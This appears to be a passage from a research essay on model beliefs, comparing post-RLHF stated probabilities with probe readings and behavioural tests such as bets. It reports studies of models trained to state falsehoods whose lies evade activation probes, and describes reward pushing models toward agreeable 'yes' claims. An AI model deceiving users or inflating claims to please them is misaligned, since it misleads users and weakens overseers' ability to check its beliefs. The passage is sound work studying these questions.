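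The table suggests that something like this accounts for much of the change. RLHF raised the log-odds of a positive claim by 1.8 where the product had the feature, 3.0 where the assistant didn't know, and 2.8 where the product lacked it. The log-odds gap between products with and without the feature shrank from 4.0 to 3.0. So the claims moved strongly towards "yes" in all three cases but, by this rough measure, kept about three quarters of their sensitivity to the facts.

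A more direct test uses models trained to say what they don't believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) ran this test on 13 such reasoning models and checked their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning. He tested two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the reasoning as lie detectors. When a prompt gave models a motive to lie, all four methods worked better in more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the probability classifier did much worse. The judge was still right 82 per cent of the time (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

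This is a reason not to rely on probes that have only been shown to catch lies told on instruction. These models learned their false statements through training, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Beliefs without looking inside

*Interpretationists* hold instead that a system has a belief if we can predict what it does by attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires. On this view, we don't need to look inside a model to find out what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for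 others, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

They then looked for one number z per case, between 0 and 1, that would explain all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

log-odds of "yes" = a + b · log[ z / (1 − z) ]

with a and b fixed for each question and b positive. They inferred z from some answers and used it to predict the rest. In the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A single stated probability contained over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions often implied different cutoffs depending on whether the question was about a bet or the cost of mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also infers belief from consistent answers to related questions, and finds that larger models are more consistent.

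These results support describing capable models as having beliefs, but they don't compare models before and after tuning. The method also ties the scale of z to the probabilities the model states. If a reward raised those probabilities and the model bet accordingly, z would rise with them and the model would look as coherent as before.

Whether such a model has a lower credence than its output suggests depends on what a belief is. An interpretationist would say that the belief itself has changed, even if a probe can still decode the old credence. Someone who takes beliefs to be internal representations could say that the old credence survives if the model still uses it for something. If the reward raised the model's stated probabilities but didn't change its bets, both would have reason to say that its credence is lower than it states, and the bets would show this without a probe.

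A model may also not have a single credence about a given case. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case five times and sampled several probabilities after each start. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. Probes applied before and after the reasoning could therefore give different numbers and both be right.

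### One statement, four numbers

Suppose a base model gives the statement "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" a probability of 0.60, and a probe fitted on its middle layers gives the same number. Post-training then raises this probe's log-odds by 1 for every statement, and the later layers add another 1 to the log-odds of "yes". The tuned model's output is then 0.92, and the frozen probe gives 0.80. Refitting the probe on the tuned model would correct for the shift and return its estimate to 0.60, but suppose the refitted probe also picks up new information from post-training and gives 0.70. The table also includes the statement's denial, to which the base model gave a probability of 0.40.

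| Measure | "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" | "Curie did not win two Nobel Prizes" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's output | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Frozen probe | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Refit probe | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Base model's output | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The four numbers are estimates of different things. The tuned output, 0.92, is the chance that the tuned model will answer "yes", which combines what the base model would have said with what the reward favoured. The base output, 0.60, is the chance that "yes" comes next in ordinary text, as estimated by the base model, which has different weights. The frozen probe's 0.80 is how often a statement would be true if the base model had produced these activations, but the tuned model produced them. The refit probe's 0.70 is how often statements are true when the tuned model's activations look like this. It is the best guide to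 whether Curie won two prizes, but it could still be the probe's estimate rather than the model's own credence.

The tuned output and the frozen probe are incoherent, which is evidence against reading either as the model's credence, since a statement and its denial can't both be probable. The refit probe's coherence is weaker evidence in its favour. If its training data contained statements and their denials with opposite labels, the probe could have learned to make their probabilities add up to 1. A harder test would use relations that the training data didn't cover. For example, the probability that Curie won prizes in both physics and chemistry should never exceed the probability that she won one in chemistry.

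Another test is to add evidence to the prompt, such as a passage that is four times as likely to appear if the statement is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a credence should then rise by log 4, or about 1.39, in log-odds. This would take the refit probe from 0.70 to 0.90 and the frozen probe from 0.80 to 0.94. Both rises are correct, so the test can't detect a constant shift. A change of scale would show up, because a score that training had multiplied by 2.5 would rise by 3.47. The test can also detect the influence of the reward if the prompt instead says only that the user would be pleased to hear "yes", since that should not change a credence about Curie.

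Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, but they think it more reasonable to expect consistency within a conversation than across training. The test is hard to run because a researcher has to know how strong the evidence is according to the model's own credences, and because added text can change activations for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

Researchers can test whether the model uses the quantity the probe measures by changing the activations directly. They would change them until the refit probe's output fell from 0.70 to 0.30, then ask related questions, such as who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes. If only the answer to the original question changed, the probe had probably detected the upcoming "yes". If the related answers and the model's stated confidence changed too, the quantity would be functioning as a belief.

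This would still not show which number is the model's own credence. If the frozen and refit probes used the same direction with different offsets, pushing along that direction would have the same effect whichever probe was right. The model's decisions could help identify the number. Suppose the tuned model accepts a bet that wins 1 point if Curie won two prizes and loses 2 if she didn't, which is worth taking above a probability of 0.67. It refuses a bet that wins 1 and loses 3, which is worth taking only above 0.75. Of the four numbers, only 0.70 fits both choices, provided the model understands the bets and tries to maximise its average points.

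If the model accepted both bets, and kept accepting them at odds up to those matching 0.92, the reward would have changed its decisions as well as its words. A user should still prefer the refit probe's 0.70 because it would be the better forecast, but it would no longer describe anything the model acts on.
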